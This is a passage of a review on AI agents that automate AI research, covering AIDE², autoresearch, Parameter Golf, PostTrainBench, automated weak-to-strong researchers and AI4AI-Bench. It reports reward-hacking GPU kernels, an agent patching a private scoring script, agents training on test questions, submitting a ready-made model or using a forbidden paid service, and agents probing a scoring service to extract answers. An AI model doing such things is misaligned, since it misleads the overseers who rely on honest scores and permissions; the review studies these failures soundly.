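OpenAI lists a 30-competition version of MLE-bench under "AI Self-Improvement" in its safety documentation for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the organisers of a Kaggle competition have already chosen the question, collected the data and decided how to score the answers. A researcher trying to improve a language model has to decide which weakness to work on and whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a much larger one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that success in many areas of research cannot and should not be reduced to a single number.

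The system of Chen and colleagues automates a small part of this judgement. Before writing a solution, the agent lists the problems that seem to limit performance and possible remedies for each. It gives every remedy a confidence b between 0 and 1 and tests the one with the highest priority:

priority = b / (N + 1)

where N is the number of times it has already worked on that problem. A remedy with a confidence of 0.8 for a problem it has tackled three times gets 0.2, so a remedy with a confidence of only 0.3 for an untouched problem goes first. On MLE-bench Lite, the agent's first complete solution won a medal in 57.6% of attempts. The same models managed 28.8% when they looked up suitable methods without diagnosing the problems first.

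The diagnosis still serves a goal set by the competition, so an agent that noticed a more important question in the data would get no credit for pursuing it.

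## AIDE²: a research agent rewritten by another over eight days

AIDE improves its competition scripts, but people at Weco, the company behind it, still had to improve AIDE itself. In 2026 they tried to automate that job. Srikanth and colleagues gave one research agent the source code of another, let it rewrite that code for eight days, and measured whether the new versions did better research. Weco announced the system, AIDE², in July, and the full paper followed in September.

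AIDE² is the most direct test so far of whether agent design is a tractable search problem. It had to beat an agent that Weco's specialists had been improving for two years.

### Two nested loops

In the inner loop, an agent a works on a single task t. It starts with some existing code x₀ and keeps writing new versions:

xᵢ = a(x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁ and their public scores)

On a delivery-routing task, for example, the public score might be the total distance driven on a set of sample maps. The agent continues until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both its model calls and running its code. It then submits one version of its choice. The agent's grade g is the mean score of the submitted versions over all the tasks, measured on private data it never sees.

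The outer loop has the same form, with whole agents in place of scripts and the grade g in place of the public score:

aₖ = a_out(a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ and their grades)

At each step, the outer agent a_out reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the best agent so far (the incumbent). If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it replaces the incumbent. This rule is greedier than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which often goes back to agents with mediocre scores.

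The tasks came from three families: training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for contest-style combinatorial problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Srikanth and colleagues mixed them so that a trick for one kind of task would raise the average score only a little. They also ran every task several times and averaged the scores.

The private data affected which rewrites were accepted. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public scores.

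Because the budget is in dollars, an agent can do better by wasting less money. A shorter prompt counts as an improvement in research ability even if each step is no better than before.

The first agent to be rewritten, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of AIDE that kept the greedy rule but not the parts specific to machine learning. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which has much the same design as AIDE₀. It also served as the human-built baseline. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents being graded ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Grading an agent costs far more than proposing one, and at these budgets Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well on the tasks as the more expensive models the researchers tried.

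### The eight-day run

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

These grades overstate the improvement, because the loop always keeps the agent with the highest grade and every grade is partly luck. Suppose that all 100 agents were equally good and that their measured grades varied around the same mean in a bell curve. One draw in a hundred from a bell curve lies more than about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred lies on average about 2.5 above it. The expected best grade would then be

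mean + 2.5 · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in g. Srikanth and colleagues don't report σ. For luck to explain the whole rise of 0.075, it would have to be 0.03. If it were 0.01, luck could add 0.025, which is a third of the rise and nearly the whole lead of 0.029 over the human-built agent.

The real effect of luck is probably smaller than this, because the agents were not all equally good. Some rejected rewrites scored 0.08 or 0.09 below the incumbent, so fewer agents were close enough to get the top grade by luck. But the researchers describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, and the seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of only 0.011 each, so some of them may have been no better than the agents they replaced.

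A false acceptance also harms later steps. They build on the lucky agent's code, and their rewrites must beat its inflated score, so the loop may reject rewrites that are better.

Nor does the number of acceptances show that the agents were improving. If all the agents were equally good, the second would beat the first half the time, the third would be the best of three a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of acceptances in 99 steps would be

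1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The three runs produced seven, two and four accepted proposals, an average of 4.3. Proposals that crashed received no grade, which slightly lowers the expected number. About one run in nine would produce seven or more by luck.

The spacing of the acceptances is slightly better evidence. If acceptances were due to luck alone, they would become rarer as the run went on, because each new agent would have to beat more earlier ones.

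| Steps | Accepted in the eight-day run | Expected if all agents were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 11 to 49 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 50 to 99 | 2 | 0.7 |

The run found more late improvements than chance would predict, which is consistent with real progress by the outer agent, but there were too few to prove it. The improvements also showed no sign of accelerating. The gaps between acceptances were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, and the last 14 steps produced no acceptances. The same agent did all the editing throughout, so there was little reason to expect the gaps to shrink.

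### Results on held-out benchmarks

To rule out luck of this kind, Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on four outside benchmarks. ALE-Bench consists of long programming contests in which a solution can always be improved slightly. MLE-bench Lite covers Kaggle competitions, and FML-bench covers academic research code. In the fourth, which they built using WeatherBench 2, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any in the search. The score is the gain in forecast skill over the unmodified model. The ± figures are standard errors.

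| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench Lite (mean percentile) | WeatherBench 2 | FML-bench (mean improvement, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Agent from step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

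In the experiment's strongest result, both discovered agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by more than luck can easily explain. The search found real improvements that carried over to new tasks.

The comparison with the human-built agent is less one-sided. On MLE-bench Lite, the final agent leads by 0.014, and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.011² + 0.007²) ≈ 0.013

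so the lead could easily be chance. The step-47 agent's lead of 0.022 is more than twice its standard error and therefore more convincing. On FML-bench the three agents are level. The only large and certain lead is on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent. Whatever Weco's engineers had achieved in two years, it didn't help on this kind of problem, which made the baseline there easy to beat.

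The discovered agents were more reliable on the weather task. Both found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three of their runs, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each reached a comparable solution at most once. The difference is large, but it comes from a single task.

Most of the improvement had come by step 47. The step-47 agent scored slightly higher than the final agent on MLE-bench Lite and WeatherBench 2, though within the margin of error, and the two were level on FML-bench. The two later rewrites brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench. The researchers point out that an average over mixed tasks will not always favour the agent that is best at each one.

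FML-bench limits the number of steps, while the other three limit the money spent. The discovered agents have no advantage over the human-built one on FML-bench, so much of their lead elsewhere may come from cheaper steps. But saving money can't be the whole explanation, because they beat the starting agent on FML-bench with the same number of steps.

### What the search changed

The starting agent nearly always refined descendants of a single draft. The final agent instead gives each draft one of five labels, such as "conservative", "aggressive rewrite" or "ensemble", and every later script inherits its parent's label. The agent chooses which label to work on next by treating the labels as arms of a bandit, a problem in which a player divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In 70% of steps it uses a rule called UCB1, which favours rarely tried arms, much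 like the tree search that Toledo and colleagues tested with AIDE. In the other 30% it picks a label at random, with better odds for labels that have produced good scripts. It then improves the best script that has the chosen label.

Every five steps, the agent also takes the best script overall and improves it under a different label, which Srikanth and colleagues call forking. Suppose a "conservative" script has reached a good score, but its last few refinements haven't improved it. Another small refinement would probably fail too, and starting from scratch would discard a good solution. When the agent forks, it keeps the script but asks for a different kind of change, perhaps combining it with other models.

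The second group of changes shortened the prompt by replacing the full history of attempts with a summary. By the end of a typical run, the final agent's prompts were 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-bench Lite, over 40 times shorter on WeatherBench 2 and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-bench. The starting agent's prompts sometimes exceeded the model's maximum length, which ended 5 of its 54 runs on FML-bench early.

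The original AIDE already gave its model a summary of earlier attempts, so the search may have partly recovered something the researchers lost when they simplified the code. This can't explain everything, because the discovered agents' prompts were also 2.6 to 14 times shorter than those of the human-built agent.

A short prompt can leave out past errors, which the model may then repeat. The search introduced a "failure memory" to prevent this. Once at least 15% of the scripts in a run have crashed, the agent adds up to three common error messages to the prompt. Below that threshold, the memory stays off and doesn't lengthen the prompt.

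Another group independently found savings of this kind. Han (2026), in *SoL-Pi*, ran an automated search over changes to the coding harness Pi and kept four mechanisms, one of which condenses the context. On 51 tasks, the new harness performed about as well as Pi while using 45% to 49% fewer tokens and costing roughly a third less. These searches seem able to find and remove wasted context fairly dependably, perhaps because the savings are easy to measure.

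One of the new rules had no effect. It subtracted a penalty for each script's distance from the median of the top candidates, which was supposed to keep the agent from submitting a script with a lucky score. But the penalty never changes the order of the candidates, and when the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it had not changed any choices. The rule survived because it was part of a rewrite that scored well for some other reason, or by luck. The discovered code is complicated, and the researchers don't know which other parts also have no effect.

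The final agent also repaired a fault in one task's private scoring script, which crashed on every test case if any one failed. The agent added a small patch so that one failure no longer affected the others. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the system repaired the fault when it could have exploited it. The patch was helpful, but it shows that the rewritten code could influence private scoring, which it isn't supposed to be able to do. The patch may also have raised the agent's score without making it any better at research. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem, since the faulty script belonged to one of the search's own tasks.

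### Ideas that the search rejected

Many of the rejected rewrites were textbook methods. One kept several separate populations of solutions and occasionally exchanged members between them, and scored 0.021 below the incumbent. Another had a language model compare candidates in pairs, and scored 0.090 below. A third added a rule for deciding when to start over, and scored 0.078 below. Three versions of majority voting at the end of a run all scored below the incumbent, the best by 0.031. In its analyses, the outer agent repeatedly blamed the extra model calls, which used up money that could have paid for more search steps.

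These results apply to a small budget and a cheap model. Most ideas also got only one try, which is weak evidence when two versions of the same idea can score 17 points apart, as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Several other proposals, such as adjusting how often the agent explores, scored too close to the incumbent to tell whether they helped.

### Less reward hacking

The researchers also tested whether selecting agents for high scores made them better at inflating those scores. They compared how fast the agents' GPU kernels ran in an isolated test and in real training programs, across 38 combinations of kernel and program. The search had not included this kind of work. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it appeared at least 2% faster in the isolated test but crashed in training or lost more than half of its speed-up there.

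The rate fell from 55% (21 of the 38 combinations) for the starting agent to 39% (15) at step 47 and 32% (12) at the end. The human-built agent's rate was also 39% (15). The drop from 21 to 12 is probably real, but a difference of three could easily be chance. The figures Weco published in July, which iCompaas' *RSI Lab* reproduces, were a little different: 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final one and 42% for the human-built one.

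The search never measured reward hacking directly, but it did discourage the similar behaviour of fitting solutions too closely to the public score, because agents that do this score badly on the private one. Over time this favours agents that look for robust solutions, and the final agent includes a fixed instruction in every code-writing prompt that says hidden data will determine the score. This instruction could plausibly help with kernels too. Srikanth and colleagues did not test the rewrites separately, so they can't say which ones lowered the rate.

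The reward-hacking rate may also have fallen because the agent found fewer apparent speed-ups, since a kernel that shows no speed-up in the isolated test can't count as reward hacking. Even the final agent produced misleading kernels in almost a third of the cases.

### The ignition test

Four days before announcing AIDE², Weco published four levels of recursive self-improvement, which iCompaas quotes. At the lowest level, "delegation", a system improves itself without help but more slowly than people would. At "net positive", it does so more efficiently than people working on the same system by hand. At "ignition", it gets better at improving itself, and at "inflection", its progress speeds up even with constant effort. Weco claims "net positive" for AIDE² and places the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and hyperagents at "delegation".

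The eight-day run could not show ignition because the human-built agent did all the editing. To test for it, Srikanth and colleagues put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each agent completed three runs of 50 steps, starting from the step-47 agent's code. The best grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent as editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent's average reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent.

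Reaching the same result in half the time could be a real second-order improvement, or it could be luck. With three runs on each side, a single run that happens to find a good rewrite early can shift the average by many steps. The researchers call the result inconclusive and claim only that the discovered agent was not obviously worse at the job. To settle the question, they would have needed more runs, followed by outside tests of every final agent, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

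The final grades may also be a poor measure of the difference. The original run ended at 0.778, so all three set-ups finished with almost the same grade, and Gemini 3 Flash may not be able to score much higher on these tasks with any harness. If so, a better improver could only get there sooner. According to the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), loops of this kind tend to level off at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well it measures improvement. A harder set of tasks would leave more room to tell two improvers apart.

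The step-47 agent's advantages may also matter less in this role. Its short prompts save money, which pays for more steps in the inner loop. In the outer loop, every run had 50 steps regardless of cost, and nearly all of the cost came from grading the candidates. The outer-loop agent has to choose good changes to a large program, and its ability to do so depends heavily on the underlying model, which was presumably Claude Opus 4.7 for both editors.

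The transfer test with hyperagents showed a clear second-order improvement, but it compared them with a very crude improver. The step-47 agent had to beat an improver that people had refined for years.

### How much of this was self-improvement

Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next step edits. In the main run, however, a fixed agent made all the rewrites, not the agent being improved. Even in the loose sense of recursive self-improvement, only the ignition-test runs that used the step-47 agent as editor come close, and that editor also stayed the same for all 50 steps.

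The experiment also has no control for the effect of building on earlier rewrites. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills that lists AIDE² among related systems, counts a gain as self-improvement only if it is measured against a control lineage. A suitable control would be 99 separate rewrites of the starting agent, with the best one kept. Independent proposals did better in tests by El and colleagues, but those agents were much simpler, and we don't know whether the same holds for AIDE². The clear gain on ALE-Bench between steps 47 and 85 suggests that building on earlier rewrites helped, but the same number of fresh attempts might have found something equally good.

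Comparing "eight days against two years" makes the search look more independent of human work than it was. The outer agent was itself the product of those two years, so the engineers' experience went into every proposal. People also chose the tasks, built the private tests and set the budgets. Weco's engineers had to build a product that was maintainable and fit with existing features, and the researchers concede that the discovered agents would be harder to deploy. A fairer test of "net positive" would give a few engineers the human-built agent, Claude Opus 4.7 and the same budget for eight days. The paper doesn't report the total cost of the run, so we can't compare it with the engineers' salaries.

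Weco has a commercial interest in the answer. According to its *Overview*, it sells an engine that uses the AIDE algorithm to improve a metric by rewriting customers' code. It also designed the ladder, ran the experiment and supplied the baseline. To show that the baseline is strong, Srikanth and colleagues compared it with six other agents on FML-bench, where it came first by a small margin. The benchmark's creators had introduced an adaptive agent that beat the same six, but Srikanth and colleagues left it out because they wanted agents developed independently of the benchmark. None of this makes the measurements wrong, and Weco reported a failed ignition test, which a company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to do. But the claim to have beaten human experts rests on one company's agent and tests, so a repeat by another group would add a lot of evidence.

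The models stayed fixed throughout the search, which limited what it could achieve. The researchers later ran the starting and final agents with two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, at $20 per run. The final agent kept its lead on ALE-Bench with both. With Gemini 3 Flash, the final agent scored 1858, more than the starting agent scored with Fable 5 (1796), so the better agent design made up for a much weaker model. The starting agent was at a disadvantage, though, because 48 of its runs hit the prompt limit and stopped early.

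The improvements were smaller on MLE-bench Lite, and with Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error. In earlier comparisons on MLE-bench, specialised harnesses similarly helped less as models improved.

The evidence suggests that improving agent design by automated search is tractable. A search of about a hundred steps found changes that improved a research agent on four benchmarks the search had never used, and made it perform at least as well as a good human-built agent. Weco could run such a search again for each new model, but each search would start with a model that someone else had trained, because the loop cannot change the model's weights.

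## Autoresearch, Parameter Golf and PostTrainBench: agents that train language models

Several experiments in 2026 let agents change how a model learns, which AIDE² could not do. The agents train models that are tiny compared with the ones they run on, so none has produced its own successor. But building a successor would take the same kind of work.

### Autoresearch

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a deliberately small program with three main files. The first contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes. The second has about 630 lines of code for training a small language model, and the agent may change any of it, including the network's structure and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training). The third, which the agent may not change, prepares the data and measures the result.

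Every training run lasts five minutes. The program then measures how well the new model predicts text that it has not trained on, in bits per byte:

bpb = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each successive token (a word or part of a word), the sum runs over the whole text, and B is the text's length in bytes. Lower is better. If the figure falls, the agent keeps its change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

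Karpathy let an agent run for two days. It carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training (Fortune, 2026). When he applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

The larger model was a useful check, because a keep-or-discard rule also keeps changes that scored better by luck. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) ran the unmodified training script several times, and its score varied between 1.094 and 1.114, so an apparent gain of 0.002 could easily be noise. Such luck wouldn't carry over to another model, so most of the 11% is probably real, even if some of the 20 changes do nothing.

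It is less clear that the job needed a language model. Much of it is choosing hyperparameters, the numbers that people set before training starts, such as the learning rate. Older programs do this without any knowledge of language models. One, CMA-ES, draws settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that score well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared such methods with agents on Karpathy's script. Given a fixed list of settings to adjust, CMA-ES and a similar method consistently beat the agents, which had trouble keeping track of what earlier trials implied. The best results came from a hybrid in which a language model was given CMA-ES's internal state, and a model with only 0.8 billion parameters was enough. Agents that could edit the code freely needed a larger model to compete with the classical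 methods.

### Rewriting the search procedure

Qu and Lu tested whether an agent could also improve the search itself. Their inner loop ran autoresearch with a DeepSeek model, with 30 experiments per run. After every five experiments, a second loop could freeze settings that had stopped helping and suggest others. After every ten, a third loop read the search program's code, looked for ideas in neighbouring fields and wrote new Python code into the running program. In one run it added a tabu list, which stops a search from returning to settings it has just tried.

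The table shows how far bits per byte fell in each run.

| Version | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoresearch | 0.009, 0.008, 0.011 | 0.009 |
| With adjusted search settings | 0.000, 0.010, 0.009 | 0.006 |
| With adjusted settings and new search code | 0.065, 0.011, 0.058 | 0.045 |
| With new search code only | 0.001, 0.063, 0.039 | 0.034 |

The full system gained five times as much as plain autoresearch, but nearly all of the difference comes from reducing the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights. The successful runs cut it from 2¹⁹ tokens to 2¹⁷ or 2¹⁸. At a quarter of the batch size, the model gets roughly four times as many updates in five minutes. The original value suited a faster chip than the one Qu and Lu used. The plain loop missed this because the DeepSeek model always tried a larger batch first. When that failed,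 it went back to repeating two small changes it had already found, with up to 22 rejections in a row.

The last row of the table makes it hard to credit the new search code with finding the smaller batch. In those runs the code never loaded, yet two of the three found it. Qu and Lu accept that these runs are not clean evidence for their method, and that three runs per version are too few. They also leave applying the outer loop to itself for future work. In the end, the search found a better value for one number, the batch size, which an ordinary tuning program would probably have tried both raising and lowering.

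### Aiden in Parameter Golf

In spring 2026 OpenAI ran a public contest called Parameter Golf, partly to find people to hire. Entrants had to train the best language model they could in ten minutes on eight H100 chips, and the weights and training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. OpenAI reran every entry on its record leaderboard and checked that each had beaten the best score at the time.

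Weco entered an agent named Aiden, which read papers and other entrants' code, ran experiments and published what worked. Jiang (2026), Weco's chief executive, reports in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that Aiden set seven of the 47 accepted records, while the most successful human entrant set three. Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days on a single H100 machine. Of its submissions, 28% reached the leaderboard, which implies it made only about 25. Other entrants built on these submissions, ten of which received at least ten citations each from other submissions. The next-ranked contributor had seven submissions with at least seven citations each.

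OpenAI approved the records, but the other figures come from Weco itself. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents, so the contest did not compare an agent with unaided people. It does show that an agent working continuously can get results that the organisers can reproduce.

Jiang traced the ideas behind Aiden's records and found that almost all came from research papers, other entrants or the community around NanoGPT, an earlier project for training small models quickly. Some were ideas that people had described in notes but given up on because they were too hard to implement. Aiden's few original ideas were mostly ways to get under the file-size limit.

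For one record, Aiden took a technique called gated attention from a paper on the Qwen models. It lowered the score from 1.0719 to 1.0680 bits per byte, but the extra parameters made the file too large. Aiden then developed a way to store the weights with less precision, which brought the file back under the limit but raised the score to 1.0718, losing nearly all of the gain. Later another entrant published CaseOps, a way to represent capital letters more efficiently. After about five days of experiments with all three techniques, Aiden reached 1.0655. Jiang's chart marks a community result of 1.0678 for comparison. If that was the best score without Aiden's additions, they lowered it by 0.0023.

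Copying also caused problems. OpenAI found that many submissions were small changes to the current leaders, and that when an invalid entry scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and built on it. Human reviewers had to catch these entries, with help from a bot that flagged suspicious ones.

### PostTrainBench

Autoresearch and Parameter Golf concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training by themselves. For each job, an agent receives a base model (one that has only been through pretraining), a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. A full test pairs each of four small base models with each of seven benchmarks, for a total of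 28 jobs.

The human-built comparison is the official version of each model, which its developer has already post-trained. The overall score is a weighted average in which each benchmark i has a weight proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (official score − base score)

This gives more weight to benchmarks where official post-training adds fewer points. For example, competition maths counts about three times as much as function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for a tool.

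In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official models scored 51.1%. Even this gain is less than it seems, because base models often give correct answers in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples into the prompt, with no training, raised their average to 18.1%.

The agents beat the models' developers in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent could sacrifice other abilities to score well on one benchmark, while Google had to build a model that is good at many things. However, the developers had far more computing time.

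Scores have risen quickly since. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for newer agents on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. The table shows the best of these alongside the March results, which are averages over all four base models.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6, four models | Official, four models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3-4B | Official, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 75.9 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
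| School maths | 41.0 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 24.7 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate science | 25.5 | 36.2 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 18.8 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Competition maths | 5.0 | 29.2 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 7.8 | 70.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

In March, the best agent closed 36% of the gap in scores between the base and official models. On Qwen3-4B, where the base model scored 4.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79%. Some of the increase may come from the choice of base model. GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining gap is widest in creative writing, where Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, with 37.2%. None of these agents had to produce a single model that does well on all seven benchmarks, as the official models do.

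Nearly all the agents in the March tests used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good example answers. They wrote up to ten versions of a training script but mostly changed the data and hyperparameters. Only Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing correct answers, and they always added it after fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its jobs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%.

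Later systems have raised scores by adding structure to the agent's harness, such as a tree that records its attempts to improve the data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates many post-training tasks, records how agents work through them, and trains another model on the records. This comes closer to recursive self-improvement than a better harness does, because the skill of training models becomes part of a model's own weights.

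### Test data and ready-made models

The rules of *PostTrainBench* forbid agents from training on the test questions or submitting any model other than the one supplied. Another language model checks each run's code and data for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score. In the tests of newer agents, the checking model flagged 23 violations by five agents.

Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 graduate science questions and repeated them ten times so the model would memorise them. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B and explained this in a comment in its script. Others were harder to spot. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test, kept the logic but renamed the functions. It also studied which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at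 them.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test, which is stored in an online folder labelled "train", so it may not have recognised the data as a test. The 89% result above came from the same agent and benchmark, but that run should be clean if the checking model missed nothing. The agent also correctly noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, but did so after hours of poor results. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context by then.

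Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations, so the evidence for a general link is weak.

### Automated researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

In the cases so far, agents mostly applied known methods. Anthropic gave its agents a problem with no good known method. In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model has to learn from the error-prone labels of a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the performance gap recovered:

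PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the score of the strong model when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% by learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.25.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They shared findings on a forum and could submit any number of solutions for scoring. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent seven days on the task.

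The human baseline was modest, however. The researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents had much more working time and could invent their own. The test data was also no longer really held out, because the agents could score their models an unlimited number of times. One agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring service by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up.

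The agents mostly combined familiar techniques in new ways. One method, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on each kind of example, uses this estimate and the strong model's own predictions to correct the labels, and then trains on them. Another, which scored 0.75, keeps only the examples whose labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues call this second method alien, meaning that people would probably not have thought of it.

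Giving each agent a different, vaguely worded direction helped a lot. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made the results worse, because the agents could no longer test an idea quickly before committing to a full experiment.

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to maths and coding data, adjusting only the hyperparameters. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding model worse. These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents hadn't developed either method on these data.

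The gain disappeared at production scale, where the improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at this scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the strong model's opinion was too crude. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with. In an August 2026 follow-up experiment on correcting faults such as deception, the agents' best method remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger.

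### Changing a number or changing the algorithm

A high score doesn't show whether an agent tuned a training method or replaced it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to separate the two. The paper defines a hyperparameter as a number that the training algorithm takes as given. An algorithmic change rewrites the algorithm itself, for instance the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) or the rule for updating the weights. The length of an edit doesn't show which kind of change it is, since one line can be enough to replace a learning rule that a thousand-line edit would leave unchanged.

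The benchmark has ten research repositories, each with its own kind of training algorithm. An agent gets four hours on one powerful chip to improve the code, with a quick approximate test to guide it. The code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the resulting model. The original algorithm gets 0.1 and a perfect result 1. For a result x better than the original's b, with x* as the optimum,

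score = 0.1 + 0.9 · (x − b) / (x* − b)

One task is to remove weights from a model while doing as little damage as possible. The benchmark measures the result by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, where 1 is perfect. The best submissions lowered perplexity from 53.4 to 13.0. On the logarithmic scale the benchmark uses, that covers 36% of the distance to the optimum and gives a score of 0.42.

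Across 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, the average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse or produced no usable model. A few tasks account for most of the gains. On the task closest to ordinary post-training, fine-tuning a small coding model, the best combination raised the success rate from 12.7% to 13.8%, and most of the others failed to beat the original.

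Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 submissions by what they changed. Of these, 141 changed only things like the length of training, the hyperparameters or which saved model to keep. The other 122 changed the algorithm, meaning the loss, the update rule, the source of supervision or the data. Their average score was 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest. Without the one task on which imitation learning reached a perfect score, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger agents change the algorithm more often, so part of the difference may be due to the agent rather than the change. Telling the models to reason longer raised the share of submissions that changed the algorithm from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

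In the best submissions, the agent started by diagnosing the problem. In the weight-removal task, one agent's first attempt had a perplexity of 572. The agent traced this to a bug that overwrote the first layer's input, so the program was using the wrong data to choose which weights to remove. It then added two rounds of distillation, a standard technique in which the damaged model learns to copy the original. On a puzzle-solving task, several agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They wrote a solver, labelled every position with its best move and trained the model on those labels.

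These changes were new to the repositories, but distillation and imitation learning are decades old. Agents can now recognise that a known method fits a problem where nobody has used it, and they do this well enough to set records in an open contest. This kind of work falls between tuning a recipe and inventing one. It could speed up research a good deal, because many published ideas never get a proper trial, but it depends on a supply of ideas from elsewhere.

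Some changes stay useful longer than others. A good batch size for one chip may be wrong for the next, whereas Adam, a widely used optimiser, has helped almost every training run since its invention. Chi and colleagues therefore expect most of any compounding gain to come from new algorithms. But Karpathy's 20 tweaks carried over to a larger model, and the more inventive weak-to-strong method did not help in production. A new method helps an agent's successor only if it works on large models, and a single full-scale training run costs far more than the five-minute experiments that let an agent try 700 ideas in two days.

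## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report about AI building AI

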